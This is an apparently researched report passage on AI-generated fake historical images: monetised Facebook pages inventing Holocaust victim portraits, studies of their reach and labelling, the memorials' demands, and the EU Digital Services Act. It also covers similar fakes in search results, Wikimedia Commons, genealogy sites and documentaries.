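The Auschwitz Memorial's Facebook page is another source. It publishes several victims' biographies a day, and anyone can see which drew the most reactions. A page owner only has to pick a successful one, have a chatbot rewrite it and add a generated picture. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* compared some of the results with the Memorial's posts. On the page "90's History", a polished portrait had replaced the grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman whom the Nazis deported to Auschwitz in 1942. Someone had also invented a birthday party with a cake for Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish child murdered in the camp.

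On 22 May 2025, two days after Newsru's article, the Auschwitz Memorial condemned "90's History" by name. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025), it called the practice a "profound act of disrespect" to the victims. The Memorial objected most to the page's pairing of names, dates and biographical facts from the Memorial's own posts with pictures that were "digital inventions, often stylized or sanitized". According to The Jerusalem Post, the Memorial also rejected any defence of the pictures as educational and called them "aestheticized distortion".

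### Pages with a previous life

People in this trade often start with an old Facebook page because a new one has no followers. Facebook lets users see a page's previous names, and Provereno found that every page it examined had changed its name several times. Until late March 2024, "90's History" had carried the name of the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office, and posts from that period were still on it. A page called "Sophia Brown" had apparently been about fitness. Amateur Photographer traced a later example, "Whispers of History", which began in March 2024 as "Indah Setiani", became "History Teller" in June 2025 and took its present name that December. Its introduction promises "true, human stories from the darkest chapters of the past".

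Provereno took the page in the Tennessee fire marshal's name for the office's official page, and suggested that hackers might have stolen some of the pages in its sample. The BBC, which published its own investigation in August 2025, concluded that pages like this had impersonated fire departments, businesses and American influencers. Neither outlet quotes the Tennessee office. The BBC's explanation seems more likely, because it found creators openly advising each other to impersonate other organisations until a page had enough followers for Meta's payment programme. Creators also advertised pages for sale or rent.

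"90's History" had passed Meta's verification as the property of a US company, Star Groups LLC, and "Historical Snapshots" as the property of Being Master LLC. Provereno could find neither company in US business records, and "Historical Snapshots" was run from Myanmar.

Once a page is ready, Facebook's recommendation system shows its posts to new readers for free. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that up to 30 percent of what people see in their feeds comes from pages they do not follow. According to Provereno, someone who likes a Yad Vashem post will probably soon see other posts about Holocaust victims, most likely from another page, even if that person follows Yad Vashem. Provereno does not describe a controlled test of this, but Possin had a similar experience when he began his study for the Neuengamme memorial in 2026. After he searched briefly with a new account,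 AI content filled his timeline, though not all of it was about the Nazi period.

### What a post earns

Meta has paid for some videos since 2017, but the important change for this trade came in 2023, when it introduced a bonus for text posts and photographs. In October 2024 it merged its payment schemes into one programme, Facebook Content Monetization, which is open by invitation only. Every page in Provereno's sample had started or changed its purpose after the 2023 bonus began. That timing fits a financial motive, but good image generators became widely available at about the same time, so the dates alone do not establish which mattered more.

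The best-known figure for the earnings comes from one post on "90's History" about Holocaust victims. Provereno estimated its income like this:

(9,600 likes + 1,270 comments + 970 shares) × $0.0065 ≈ $77

The reaction counts are real, though slightly rounded. The rate of $0.0065 per reaction is an estimate that Provereno attributes to experts, and the calculation applies it equally to likes and shares. Provereno also could not confirm that "90's History" was in the payment programme, because Meta does not publish a member list. The $77 is therefore what the post could have earned, and it may have earned nothing.

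A post that successful is rare, and the business depends on volume. Each page in the investigation published between 10 and 50 posts a day. Provereno estimates that most creators in the programme earn $10 to $20 a day. Martin Degeling of the research group AI Forensics says in *Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm*, an AFP report published by BSS, that such income would not support anyone in Europe or the United States, but that in poorer countries "you can live off that".

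Provereno's formula may already be out of date. Cinque (2026), in *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*, explains that since March 2026 Meta has based payments more on "qualified views", meaning views that Meta considers eligible, and on how long people watch. Creators can see an approximate rate per thousand qualified views, but Meta does not disclose how it weighs the signals. Facebook paid creators about $2 billion in 2024 and nearly $3 billion in 2025, but nobody outside Meta knows how much of that went to fake history.

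### Who runs the pages

The BBC traced many of the images to content creators in Pakistan who work closely together on ways to earn money from Facebook. One account, under the name Abdul Mughees, had posted AI pictures with stories about a child hiding under floorboards and a baby left on the railway tracks outside a camp. The account also posted screenshots with claimed earnings of $20,000 from social media programmes, including Meta's, and what appeared to be more than 1.2 billion views in four months. The BBC could not verify any creator's earnings.

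It also interviewed Fazal Rahman, a Pakistani man whose only income comes from such programmes. He said he did not make Holocaust pictures himself, and at first he did not know what the word meant, but he belonged to the same Facebook groups as people who made them. He considered history a reliable topic and estimated that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month if it appealed to audiences in Britain, the United States and Europe, because a view from the West was worth about eight times as much as one from Asia.

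Creators can choose the Holocaust as a subject without knowing any history. In one instructional video that the BBC watched, the presenter asked a chatbot for important historical events to post about, and its answers included the Holocaust. When a reporter for Amateur Photographer later asked ChatGPT which historical period would be most profitable on Facebook, it recommended the Second World War.

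Investigators have found page owners in many countries. The BBC also located accounts in India, Vietnam, Thailand and Nigeria. AFP counted at least a dozen pages and groups in July 2025, many with administrators in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, according to CP24. These locations come largely from information Facebook displays about pages, which is not always reliable. The listed location of "90's History" was the United States.

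Provereno looked for a single organisation behind the pages and found none. It compared the pages' histories, first AI pictures and the online traces of their apparent owners, and found little in common. Some stories appeared on more than one page, probably because owners copied each other's successes. The BBC uses the word "network", but the people it describes share tips and groups and seem to work for themselves. If so, removing any one page or operator will do little to reduce the supply of fake photographs, since others already know the same methods and can buy another page.

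### Survivors who could correct the record

In August 2026, AAP FactCheck examined posts about people who had survived the camps and later settled in Australia. In *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, Summers (2026) asked one of them, Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland, about an old-looking photograph that supposedly showed him at eight. Kraus said it was not him. He had worn glasses at that age, and the boy in the picture had none.

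The text under the picture was also wrong. It said Kraus was born in Czechoslovakia in 1936 and deported to Theresienstadt and then Auschwitz. Both the year and country of birth were incorrect, and he never reached Auschwitz, because the train taking his family there changed course after bombs destroyed a bridge. He described this in his 2020 memoir, *Slow Train to Auschwitz*. The person or program that wrote the post may have misread the title to mean that he arrived there. "It is made up, but not totally," Kraus told AAP.

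For survivors who had died, AAP relied partly on relatives. A grandson of Olga Horak, who survived five camps, rejected a supposed portrait of her at 18. The son of Eddie Jaku, a well-known Holocaust educator, said pictures of a boy with Jaku's name looked nothing like his father. A picture supposedly showing Regina Zielinski, a survivor of Sobibor, seemed to be based on a different survivor. AAP also used software from Meta and Google to confirm that some of the pictures were AI-generated, but the software could not establish whether a birthplace was wrong or a boy had worn glasses. Within a generation, nobody will be left to answer such questions from memory, and historians will have only the documents.

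Most of the accounts AAP found were run from Pakistan, according to the details Facebook displays. Some pictures had an AI label, but many did not.

### Possin's study of 100 posts

Journalists tend to write about the most striking examples, and Possin's study of 50 images and 50 videos is the closest to a systematic count. He first searched Facebook for "Neuengamme" and for the camp's name in English and German, limiting the results to recent posts. After recording everything from his chosen period, he completed the sample with posts that Facebook suggested and posts he found through general searches for "concentration camps". He aimed for variety so that a few very active accounts would not dominate, but one account, "Forgotten Chapters", still supplied 12 of the posts.

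He then recorded the formal features of each post, such as its likes and labels, and in a second round what the picture or video showed. A post could belong to more than one category:

| Recurring subject | Share of the 100 posts |
| --- | --- |
| Prisoners helping or comforting each other | 33 percent |
| Portraits of individual prisoners | 30 percent |
| Grateful prisoners with their liberators | 28 percent |
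| Children or teenagers as prisoners | 24 percent |
| Prisoners as a faceless crowd | 19 percent |
| The liberators' point of view | 19 percent |
| Perpetrators and their brutality | 18 percent |
| Forced labour | 10 percent |
| Acts of remembrance | 5 percent |

Eighty-one of the posts show prisoners in striped clothing, but only 11 show dead or badly injured prisoners. Possin suggests that respect for the dead or Facebook's rules on violence might explain this. Forty-five posts show deep mud with puddles, and none seems to show hot summer weather. In the stories, prisoners share bread, hold hands or smuggle small parcels for the resistance. Possin concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down. This is still a serious distortion, because a reader who knew the camps only from these posts would think of them mainly as places of solidarity and rescue.

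Sixty-two percent of the videos contain speech. In 22 percent, an AI-generated narrator speaks English in the style of a documentary. The narration sometimes stops before the story ends, perhaps because most of the clips last only 8 to 16 seconds.

The captions add much to the posts' credibility. Half are longer than about 100 words, and the longest has 565. Eighty-two percent name a specific place. Twenty percent tell the story of an individual prisoner without naming them, and another 16 percent name the prisoner. Possin did not check how many of these people existed. The style resembles that of a memorial's posts, including the hashtag #neverforget, which appears in 27 of the 42 posts with hashtags.

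About a quarter of the posts showed signs of copying. Some captions had quotation marks around the whole text or broke off mid-sentence. Others ended with "See less", the button Facebook displays under a long post, evidently copied along with the text. A few identical captions appeared with different pictures. Possin thinks that people did very little of the work and that some accounts may run without them, though he admits that finished posts cannot prove this.

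### How many people the posts reach

The accounts in the sample were small. The median was about 8,400 followers, counting an account again for each of its posts, and the largest had 68,205. The median post had 4 comments and 5.5 shares besides its 115 likes. At Provereno's rate of $0.0065 per reaction, that comes to

(115 + 4 + 5.5) × $0.0065 ≈ $0.81

Ten such posts a day would earn about $8 and fifty about $40, which is close to Provereno's estimate of $10 to $20 for most creators. But if income rose in proportion to followers, Rahman's figure of $1,000 a month for 300,000 followers would give a page with 8,400 only $28 a month. The two rules of thumb differ by a factor of roughly ten or more, so neither is a good guide to what these accounts earn. Many may earn nothing yet. Experts cited by Provereno believed the earlier photo bonus required 10,000 followers, and some of these pages could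 still be building an audience.

Possin found no viral post, but his method made finding one unlikely. He searched mainly for recent posts, which had had little time to collect likes, and started from a camp much less famous than Auschwitz. The year before, the BBC had seen fake Auschwitz pictures with tens of thousands of likes and shares. It is also unclear how many reactions came from people. Many of the accounts had similar numbers of followers, between 5,000 and 15,000, and Possin says bots may have been reacting to each other's posts.

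### Which posts had labels

Meta had marked 52 percent of the images as AI-generated, but only 16 percent of the videos. Overall, 56 percent of the posts had no label from either Meta or the account that posted them. Possin also looked for generators' watermarks and for warnings from users in the comments that Facebook ranked as most relevant. He found such warnings under one post in five, but about 40 percent of the posts had no label, watermark or warning.

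Labels appeared on 26 of the 50 images but only 8 of the 50 videos. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it could still result from how he selected the posts. For example, if "Forgotten Chapters" mostly posted videos without labels, that one account would explain part of the difference.

Possin acknowledges that his sample was not random and that his preference for variety gave the most active accounts less weight than they have in a real feed. No one can therefore calculate from his study what share of all fake camp pictures on Facebook have labels. He calls the results a snapshot, but they are good evidence that dozens of accounts were posting this material in the summer of 2026 and that Meta had failed to label a lot of it.

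Ninety-nine of the posts were aimed at English speakers, which makes sense if Western views pay best, but this result probably also depends on the search. In FAZ's *KI-Fakes zum Holocaust* (2026), the historian Iris Groschek also named pages with German titles, such as "Deutsche Nostalgie" and "Die Kriegschronik", so German-language fakes may be more common than Possin's single example suggests.

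### The memorials' open letter

On 13 January 2026, two weeks before International Holocaust Remembrance Day, German memorials and archives published an open letter to social media platforms. GedenkstättenForum's *Konsequentes Vorgehen gegen KI-generierte Holocaust-Verfälschungen auf Social Media-Plattformen* (2026) lists the memorials at Buchenwald, Dachau, Bergen-Belsen and Ravensbrück and the Jewish Museum Berlin among the first signatories. Dozens of other institutions signed later, including the memorial at Mauthausen in Austria and Kazerne Dossin in Belgium.

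According to the letter, content farms want clicks and advertising income, while others use AI pictures deliberately to blur the facts or swap the roles of victims and perpetrators. Most of the evidence from Facebook concerns content farms. The signatories accept that AI can be useful in teaching history, but they want platforms to look for AI content that distorts history without waiting for complaints, and to let users report it as misinformation. They ask platforms to exclude the accounts responsible "from all monetization programs", in the English text from the Arolsen Archives, an international archive on Nazi persecution that also signed. They also want platforms to label all AI-generated content, remove any that is unlabeled, and work with memorials to improve detection.

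The request about money addresses the cause of the posts. A label doesn't change the page owner's reason for posting, and an owner whose post is removed loses only a few minutes of work. Owners who can't earn anything from an account have no reason to keep posting unless they have a political motive.

Two weeks later, Groschek told AFP that TikTok had said it wanted to exclude such accounts from payment and introduce "automated verification", according to Lehn and Yvon in *Clickbait and ‘AI slop’ distort memory of Holocaust*. None of the American companies, including Meta, had replied to the memorials. However, Meta told German television that it had deleted a number of reported accounts for inauthentic behaviour and that users who broke its community standards could not earn money, as Amateur Photographer reports. Meta also said that AI-generated content was technically difficult to detect.

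A fake photograph of a Holocaust victim does not necessarily break Meta's community standards. When the BBC asked Meta about several pages in August 2025, a spokesperson said that the fake images did not violate the company's content policies. Meta removed the pages anyway, for impersonation, trading in pages and spam. The Auschwitz Memorial had flagged some of them in June, but they stayed up for about two months, until the BBC asked about them. A page owner who used an honest name and did not buy the page would apparently have broken no rule.

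Jan-Hinrik Schmidt, a media researcher in Hamburg, thinks platforms currently have little interest in regulating content of any kind, according to Leibniz-HBI's *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). Meta still pays independent fact-checkers in many countries, but in 2025 it ended that programme in the United States and began replacing it with notes written by users. Provereno looked at several viral posts about child victims and found no such notes on any of them.

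### What the Digital Services Act requires

Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported the letter and reminded the platforms that they had "obligations" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Act imposes duties on Meta, but they cover less than the memorials asked for.

Under Article 16, a platform must let people report content they consider illegal and must decide on these reports diligently. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany, but a picture of a sympathetic, invented victim does not deny the Holocaust and is probably legal in most cases. The memorials want Facebook to accept reports about false but legal history, which Article 16 does not require. Article 8 also forbids governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post.

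Articles 34 and 35 are more promising for the memorials. They apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook. These platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their recommendation systems, at least once a year and take reasonable and effective measures against them. The law does not list damage to the historical record as a systemic risk, but the memorials could argue that mass-produced images of fake victims harm human dignity and public debate, which it does list.

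Article 35 also lists examples of suitable measures, including prominent markings on generated pictures that closely resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. That description fits a fake scene at Auschwitz fairly well, but it fits an invented girl on a tricycle less well because she resembles nobody in particular. The listed measures are options, so a platform can argue that it has dealt with the risk in some other way. The Act does not explicitly require platforms to stop paying for such pictures.

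The European Commission can fine a large platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. On Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the maximum would be almost $10 billion. To fine Meta over fake Holocaust pictures, the Commission would have to show that the company's measures as a whole were inadequate, which would take more evidence than a collection of bad posts.

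### What Meta has changed since

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* that original posts would get more reach and money and unoriginal ones less. Accounts that keep publishing copied material can lose their payments, according to Neowin's *Meta explains what it does to creators who post unoriginal content*. The changes could hurt pages that repost each other's pictures or the Memorial's texts, but do much less against new fakes, since a newly generated portrait is not a copy of anyone's post. Provereno quotes a Reddit user who had already made this point while advertising an automated system for Facebook's photo bonus: "All the images are original".

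Meta does not always enforce its payment rules. In August, Landymore (2026) reported in *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* that the company had been paying prominent neo-Nazi accounts through its invitation-only programme. Cinque describes similar findings by ABC News Verify about Australian accounts, some of whose posts seemed to conflict with Meta's payment policies. Meta responded that it disables earnings for creators who break the rules. These accounts were different from the Holocaust picture pages, but the cases suggest that Meta does little to check what an account publishes before inviting it to the programme.

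The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, also pressed for better labels. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a case about a fake video from the 2025 war between the two countries, the Board called for separate rules on AI-generated content, stronger detection tools and more information about where pictures come from. Summers reports that in August the Auschwitz Memorial again asked for limits on Holocaust stories with AI-generated pictures, because these "replace authentic historical evidence with fiction".

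On 2 December 2026 Meta extended its labelling requirement, which had covered realistic video and audio, to photorealistic still images, effective immediately (EconoTimes, *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content*, 2026). When Meta detects an unlabelled realistic AI picture, it limits the picture's reach and notifies the account. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram will also stop recommending repeat offenders to new users. Pictures that are obviously unreal, and photographs with only minimal edits, need no label.

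This rule comes closer to the memorials' demands than anything Meta did before. If Meta enforces it, fewer people should see unlabelled fakes, which should reduce the income from them. But it is doubtful that Meta can enforce it, because the rule depends on detection. In the summer of 2026, Meta had labelled only about half of the still images that Possin collected. Videos were labelled even less often, although the requirement already applied to realistic ones. Only about one post in ten was labelled by the account alone, so voluntary disclosure had not made up for what Meta missed.

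The memorials' letter asked platforms to remove unlabelled AI pictures and to stop paying accounts that spread false history. Under its new rule, Meta leaves the pictures online, and an account can make one eligible for recommendation again by adding the label. A page may therefore still publish a portrait and biography of an Auschwitz victim who never existed, as long as it discloses that AI made the picture.

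## Other documented cases, and how fakes enter search results and reference sites

A disclosure on Facebook is attached to the post, so it usually disappears when somebody saves the picture and uploads it elsewhere. Fake photographs of earthquakes, inventors, pop groups and enslaved rebels have also spread. Some were first presented openly as fiction, while others were never labelled.

| What the picture supposedly shows | Who made or posted it | Labelled as fiction at first? | What gave it away |
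| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 2001 Cascadia earthquake | A Reddit user | Yes, by the name of the forum | There was no such earthquake |
| Hiroshima, the shooting of Lee Harvey Oswald | Unnamed Midjourney users | Yes, by appearing on Midjourney | They were on an image generator's own site |
| The Rothschilds with a demon | Unknown; the earliest known copy is on Tumblr | In effect, because it appeared among obvious AI pictures | Distorted faces and older copies |
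| Henry Ford, the Wright brothers | The Facebook page "Past Perspectives" | No | Archive photographs of the same men |
| The Beatles, Prince Philip | The Facebook page "Age of Exploration" | No | Agency photographs from the same years |
| A Bengali woman carrying a merchant, 1903 | Unknown | Apparently not | A hidden watermark and no earlier copies |
| Solomon Fairfax, an avenger of the 1850s | The YouTube channel "Liturgy of Fear" | No | No trace of the story before September 2025 |

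### Disasters that never happened

In March 2023, users of the image generator Midjourney were filling a Reddit forum with pictures of invented disasters. One set showed "The 2001 Great Cascadia 9.1 Earthquake & Tsunami" devastating the west coast of North America. Chloe Xiang's Vice article *People Are Creating Records of Fake Historical Events Using AI* described it, along with sets showing a "Blue Plague" in the Soviet Union of the 1970s and a solar storm that blacked out the United States in July 2012. The sets usually included the press conferences and cleanup that followed, as a real news archive would. A real but much smaller earthquake struck near Seattle in February 2001, so a hasty search might seem to confirm the Cascadia pictures.

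A user called Arctic_Chilean made the solar storm set and captioned it in the style of a photo agency, including a picture of Barack Obama addressing the nation. In the comments, Arctic_Chilean explained that the set was a "what-if" based on a real solar eruption. Xiang's article does not name the maker of the Cascadia set, but it credits Arctic_Chilean with a picture of a burning city and an official in front of rubble. That picture fits an earthquake better than a solar storm, so the same person may have made both sets.

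Regular users of the forum knew without a label that the pictures there came from Midjourney. If someone copied a picture and its caption to another site, people there would not have that information. Xiang does not report that this happened to the Cascadia pictures or that anyone believed them. The pictures are well known as an example of what could go wrong, but there is little evidence that they misled people.

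Another user, Jordan Rhone, posted four grainy pictures of a film crew staging the 1969 Moon landing. Rhone wanted to mock conspiracy theorists and told Vice that people who saw their theory illustrated would find it disappointing and believe it less.

The fact-checking site Snopes found the earliest known copy of a black-and-white picture of two men, two children and a demon in front of a house on a Tumblr account, where it had appeared in May 2023 among other pictures that were clearly AI-generated. People then reused it to joke about the British royal family, the Trumps and the family of the Conservative politician Jacob Rees-Mogg. In April 2024 an X account posted it as a photograph of the Rothschilds, the banking family at the centre of many antisemitic conspiracy theories. That post had more than 8 million views when Snopes checked it. Many viewers probably took it for another joke,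 but some asked whether the photograph was real, and nothing in the post pointed to the Tumblr account.

### New angles on photographed events

In October 2024 the news agency AFP described Midjourney images of the atomic bomb exploding over Hiroshima, the Soviet-led invasion of Prague in 1968, and Jack Ruby shooting Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's suspected assassin. In the story, which The Star published as *Fake AI history photos cloud the past*, the artist Marina Amaral said that such images often show events that predate photography or are poorly documented.

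Those three events do not fit her description. People photographed the cloud over Hiroshima from the air and from the ground, a newspaper photographer caught the moment Ruby fired, and photographers followed the tanks through Prague. The AI images add a view that no camera recorded. A viewer who knows that a scene was heavily photographed may find an unfamiliar angle easier to believe, because unpublished frames do sometimes turn up in archives. AFP does not report that anyone mistook these images for real photographs. The images it describes as widely shared include ones of a starving mother and child in the Great Depression and an exhausted soldier in Vietnam.

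Fake footage has the same appeal as fake photographs. DW's *Why are "historical" AI videos so popular?* (2026) examined a clip on X that supposedly came from a surveillance camera at Chernobyl in 1986. Other users had identified it as fake in a note under the post, and the on-screen text misspelled the word "moment".

A fake can also circulate under the caption of a real photograph. In June 2026, a picture of a woman with a man on her back spread on Instagram and Facebook, captioned "A Bengali woman carrying a British merchant" and dated 1903. An X account posted a cropped copy with a different caption.

 

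Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Photo Labeled With Recycled Caption 'Bengali Woman Carrying A British Merchant'*, found no copy of the image older than that month, and OpenAI's verification tool detected SynthID, a hidden watermark, in it. But a search for the caption led to a different, genuine photograph that had been on Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's media library, since 2013. A reader who searched for the caption without comparing the pictures would have concluded that the fake was real.

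An Instagram user who had posted the fake apologised and wrote that the real photograph showed a Burmese woman and a French colonialist, but the description on Commons says the woman is from Sikkim and the man is a British merchant. Thompson treats the Instagram version as unverified. The genuine photograph had circulated for years with various captions, which made it easier to attach one of them to a fake.

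### Famous faces and unknown families

AAP FactCheck examined two Facebook pages that mixed fakes into what looked like ordinary history posts. One of them, "Past Perspectives", posted a picture supposedly showing Henry Ford in his first car in 1896 (Williams, 2024, *AI used to generate fake history photos*). The man doesn't look like Ford in a photograph from that year in the Detroit Public Library's digital collections, and the car has a steering wheel, whereas the real one had a tiller.

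The page's caption for a picture of the Wright brothers describes a "black-and-white photograph" of the plane in the air "against a clear blue sky", but the plane in the picture is on the ground. The caption reads like a prompt, or a chatbot's description of the picture somebody wanted, and whoever posted it apparently did not compare it with the image. The page also posted both a genuine photograph and a fake one of the Abernathy brothers, two American boys with a motorcycle. Followers who checked the genuine photograph would have had some reason to trust the fake.

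The second page, "Age of Exploration", posted fake photographs of the Beatles recording "Tomorrow Never Knows" in 1966 and of an 18-year-old Prince Philip meeting the future Queen Elizabeth in 1939. AAP compared both with agency photographs in *History being rewritten with AI images of The Beatles, Auschwitz liberation* (Williams, 2025). The band members in the fake looked quite different from the real Beatles, and the fake Philip was going bald, though the real one had a full head of hair at 18. AAP does not say who ran either page. The posts resemble those of the Holocaust pages that earn money from engagement, but there is no evidence that these two pages were paid.

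Comparison with other photographs works for famous people because they left so many, but it fails for unknown families. In July 2025 a Facebook post showed two elderly brothers, Samuel and Solomon, holding what was supposedly the only surviving photograph of them with their mother, taken in 1952. Malashenko (2025), in *Composite Image Does NOT Authentically Show Brothers Samuel And Solomon*, found inconsistencies typical of AI, and two online detectors also flagged it as AI-generated. The post cleverly supplies its own provenance by showing an old print in the hands of the people it depicts. The claim that no other photograph survives also explains in advance why viewers will not find one.

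### Invented Black history

Solomon Fairfax was supposedly a "Grim Reaper" who spent four years in the 1850s taking revenge on slaveholders. Two videos about the legend have more than a million views each. In *The AI Myth of Solomon Fairfax* (2026), the editor of Scalawag, a magazine about the American South, traces the story to "Liturgy of Fear", a YouTube channel that posts almost exclusively AI-generated stories about slavery. Its other heroes include a man who burned nine masters alive and one who crushed the windpipes of nine more. At least four similar channels exist.

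The lack of any earlier trace is strong evidence against Fairfax, because newspapers would almost certainly have reported a series of slaveholder murders. It would be much weaker evidence against a less dramatic story. The US censuses of 1850 and 1860 listed most enslaved people under their owner's name, with their age and sex but not their own names, and few enslaved people ever sat for a photographer. Records are therefore unlikely to contradict a forger who invents an enslaved seamstress and gives her a plausible portrait.

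Kahlil Greene, who writes a newsletter on neglected history, criticised the wider trend in *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions* (September 2026). He describes accounts that run AI narration over AI images and present invented stories as lost history about slavery or Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. He argues that viewers who learned almost no Black history at school have no way to check these stories. Greene names none of the history accounts, gives no audience figures for them, and says he competes with them for readers. The Fairfax videos give his headline some support, though a million views may come from far fewer than a million people, and not all of them will have believed the story.

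Good records do not always prevent fakes. Scalawag found a video about Harriet Tubman, who escaped slavery and led others to freedom, with an AI-generated portrait that looks nothing like her, even though several verified photographs of her survive. The video claimed to reveal what she did in years when she "vanished from the historical record", and it filled this real gap in her biography with an invented account.

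### Search results

In 1983, the Soviet Union planted a story in an Indian newspaper claiming that the US army had created AIDS. Other newspapers repeated it, two East German scientists claimed to have proof, and in 1987 it reached the American broadcaster CBS. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a Swiss defence report, uses this case to explain "information laundering", in which a claim gains credibility and loses its source as it moves from one outlet to the next. Fake photographs can go through much the same process without anyone planning it.

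The clearest example is an AI-generated selfie of the "Tank Man", the unidentified protester who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Somebody posted it on Reddit's Midjourney forum in early 2023. About six months later it was the first Google result for "tank man", according to 404 Media's *First Google Search Result for Tiananmen Square "Tank Man"* (2023). Reddit users could tell from the forum's name that the picture was AI-generated, but Google showed it without that context. It appeared in the panel of facts that Google displays for well-known subjects, which gave it more authority than an ordinary result. Google removed it after 404 Media asked about it, and said that its rules for this feature do not allow inaccurate content on topics of public interest.

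Journalists and users have found similar results for other subjects:

- In November 2023 the first image for the Hawaiian singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole was AI-generated and had no label, as Digital Trends' *Fake AI images are showing up in Google search* reported. OECD's *AI-Generated Images of Singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole Mislead Google Search Users* (2023) lists the case in a database of AI incidents.
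- In March 2025 the top image for Vincent van Gogh was a realistic AI face based on his self-portraits. The Daily Dot traced it to an article in the Spanish publication *El Correo*.
- The largest image for the painter Hieronymus Bosch was an AI version of his *Garden of Earthly Delights* from a blog full of AI slop, according to 404 Media's *Google Serves AI Slop as Top Result*.

The Van Gogh case is arguably the most worrying of these, even though nobody seems to have meant to deceive. An established publication used the face as an illustration, and search engines have good reason to rank such publications highly. All these cases came to light because somebody noticed a wrong picture of a very famous subject. They do not show how often such errors occur, and journalists are much less likely to cover errors about obscure people. AI search answers draw on many of the same web pages, so they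 could presumably repeat the same mistakes.

### Wikimedia Commons

Wikimedia Commons accepts AI-generated files if they have an educational purpose. A 2024 copy of its category *AI-generated images of historical events* contains only six files, including an "oil painting" of the execution of Louis XVI. This count includes only labelled files, so it can't show how many unlabelled ones there are.

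Labeling an image as AI-generated on Commons also does not guarantee that the next user will see the label. In April 2026, someone reported that the Wikipedia app had suggested an AI-generated image for an article and that a user had added it, assuming it was suitable because another language edition already used it. English Wikipedia generally discourages such images. The public bug report, *Image Suggestions uses AI-generated images from Commons* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026), does not say whether the image was historical. Someone had already marked the file as AI-generated in its structured data, which software can read, but the suggestion system did not check that field. One engineer warned that a filter would be only a partial solution because tagging depends on the uploader.

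Restored photographs are a harder problem for Wikimedia Commons because uploaders often think they are improving the images. Its guideline *Upscaling* compares a 1938 newspaper photograph of the Egyptian singer Umm Kulthum with two AI-enlarged versions. One version is missing what may be a ring and a thin bracelet, and the other is missing what may be a second bracelet. The two versions also differ in the shape of her nose, the colour of her eyes and where she is looking. Either version could mislead a fashion historian, because the software guessed some of the details.

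The guideline generally bans such files, except when a Wikimedia project uses them or the original is inaccessible. The second exception is understandable, but it allows altered versions when nobody can compare them with the source.

The same guideline includes an AI-enlarged picture of Alex Pretti, whose shooting in Minneapolis was the subject of the altered picture in the US Senate. A user found the enlarged picture on Reddit and uploaded it to Commons without looking closely. The enlarged picture also appeared on television news.

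### Family trees and grave pages

Jen Schaefer, a professional genealogist in Minneapolis, discovered that a stranger had used AI to dramatically change her grandparents' photographs and uploaded the results to Find a Grave, a website where volunteers create memorial pages for the dead. *AI-Altered Family Photos* (Taylor, 2026) reports that she described the case on a podcast in October 2026. The stranger's motive is unclear, but people who do this may well think they are being kind.

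Unlike the S-21 portraits, these pictures did not have originals held by a museum. Schaefer recognised the alterations because she knew the originals. A distant cousin who found the page would have had no reason to suspect them, and could have copied the altered faces into another family tree.

Find a Grave forbids "AI-generated or digitally created images" on its memorial pages but relies on users to notice them. Someone who finds an incorrect photograph is supposed to contact the person who added it and, if there is no timely reply, ask the site to remove it. The ban's wording fits a wholly invented portrait better than an altered photograph, although the site could reasonably apply it to both.

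FamilySearch, a large free genealogy site, has less clear rules. In June 2026 the user JonoT complained, in a thread titled *Please ban AI generated images*, that somebody had added AI versions of an old photograph to his ancestors' profiles. The software had coloured the picture, changed details of faces, hair and clothes, and replaced the studio background. Users soon disagreed about whether the rules already forbade this. A moderator, giving a personal opinion, wrote that users could not upload AI-modified images as photos. Another user replied that the written guidelines did not mention AI and banned only edits that make a picture "inaccurate, false, or misleading".

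The second user also made a good objection to banning AI as such. A genuine photograph of a First World War soldier, attached to a man who died in the 1880s, is just as wrong as an invented portrait. Genealogists had this problem long before AI. Unlike an invented portrait, though, a misattributed photograph shows a real soldier, whom someone may one day identify.

Another participant reported that someone kept setting the same unsuitable image as the portrait on people's profiles. These uploads went directly to the portrait and did not appear in the edit history, so nobody could tell who was responsible, although the site could easily have recorded this. The Quantum Record's *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records* reports that a coalition of genealogists advises people to label altered pictures visibly, cite the original and never use the altered version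 as evidence of identity, place or time.

### Documentaries, agencies and books

In 2023 a group of documentary producers founded the Archival Producers Alliance and published an open letter about AI in their industry. According to the Oman Observer, the undisclosed uses they listed included AI-generated "historical" images and fake newspaper articles. Non-disclosure agreements sometimes hid such practices, which may be why specific examples are rare. The producers were in a position to know about these practices, but outsiders cannot check how common they were.

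The best-known accusation, which remains disputed, concerns *What Jennifer Did*, a Netflix film about the Canadian murder case of Jennifer Pan. The film included photographs of her with misshapen hands and other oddities, which 404 Media's *Netflix Doc ‘What Jennifer Did’ Uses AI Images* treated as fake additions to the historical record. An executive producer, Jeremy Grimaldi, denied using AI. According to NBCU Academy's *Welcome to the ‘Wild West’ of Generative AI in Documentaries*, he said that the photographs really showed Pan and that the filmmakers had changed only the background, to protect a source. His explanation does not obviously account for the hands, and even if it is true, viewers saw altered photographs without being told.

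An AI-generated image in a documentary could end up in agency catalogues and schoolbooks, as the film shot of the burning Reichstag did, but a historian tracing the AI image would find no original film.

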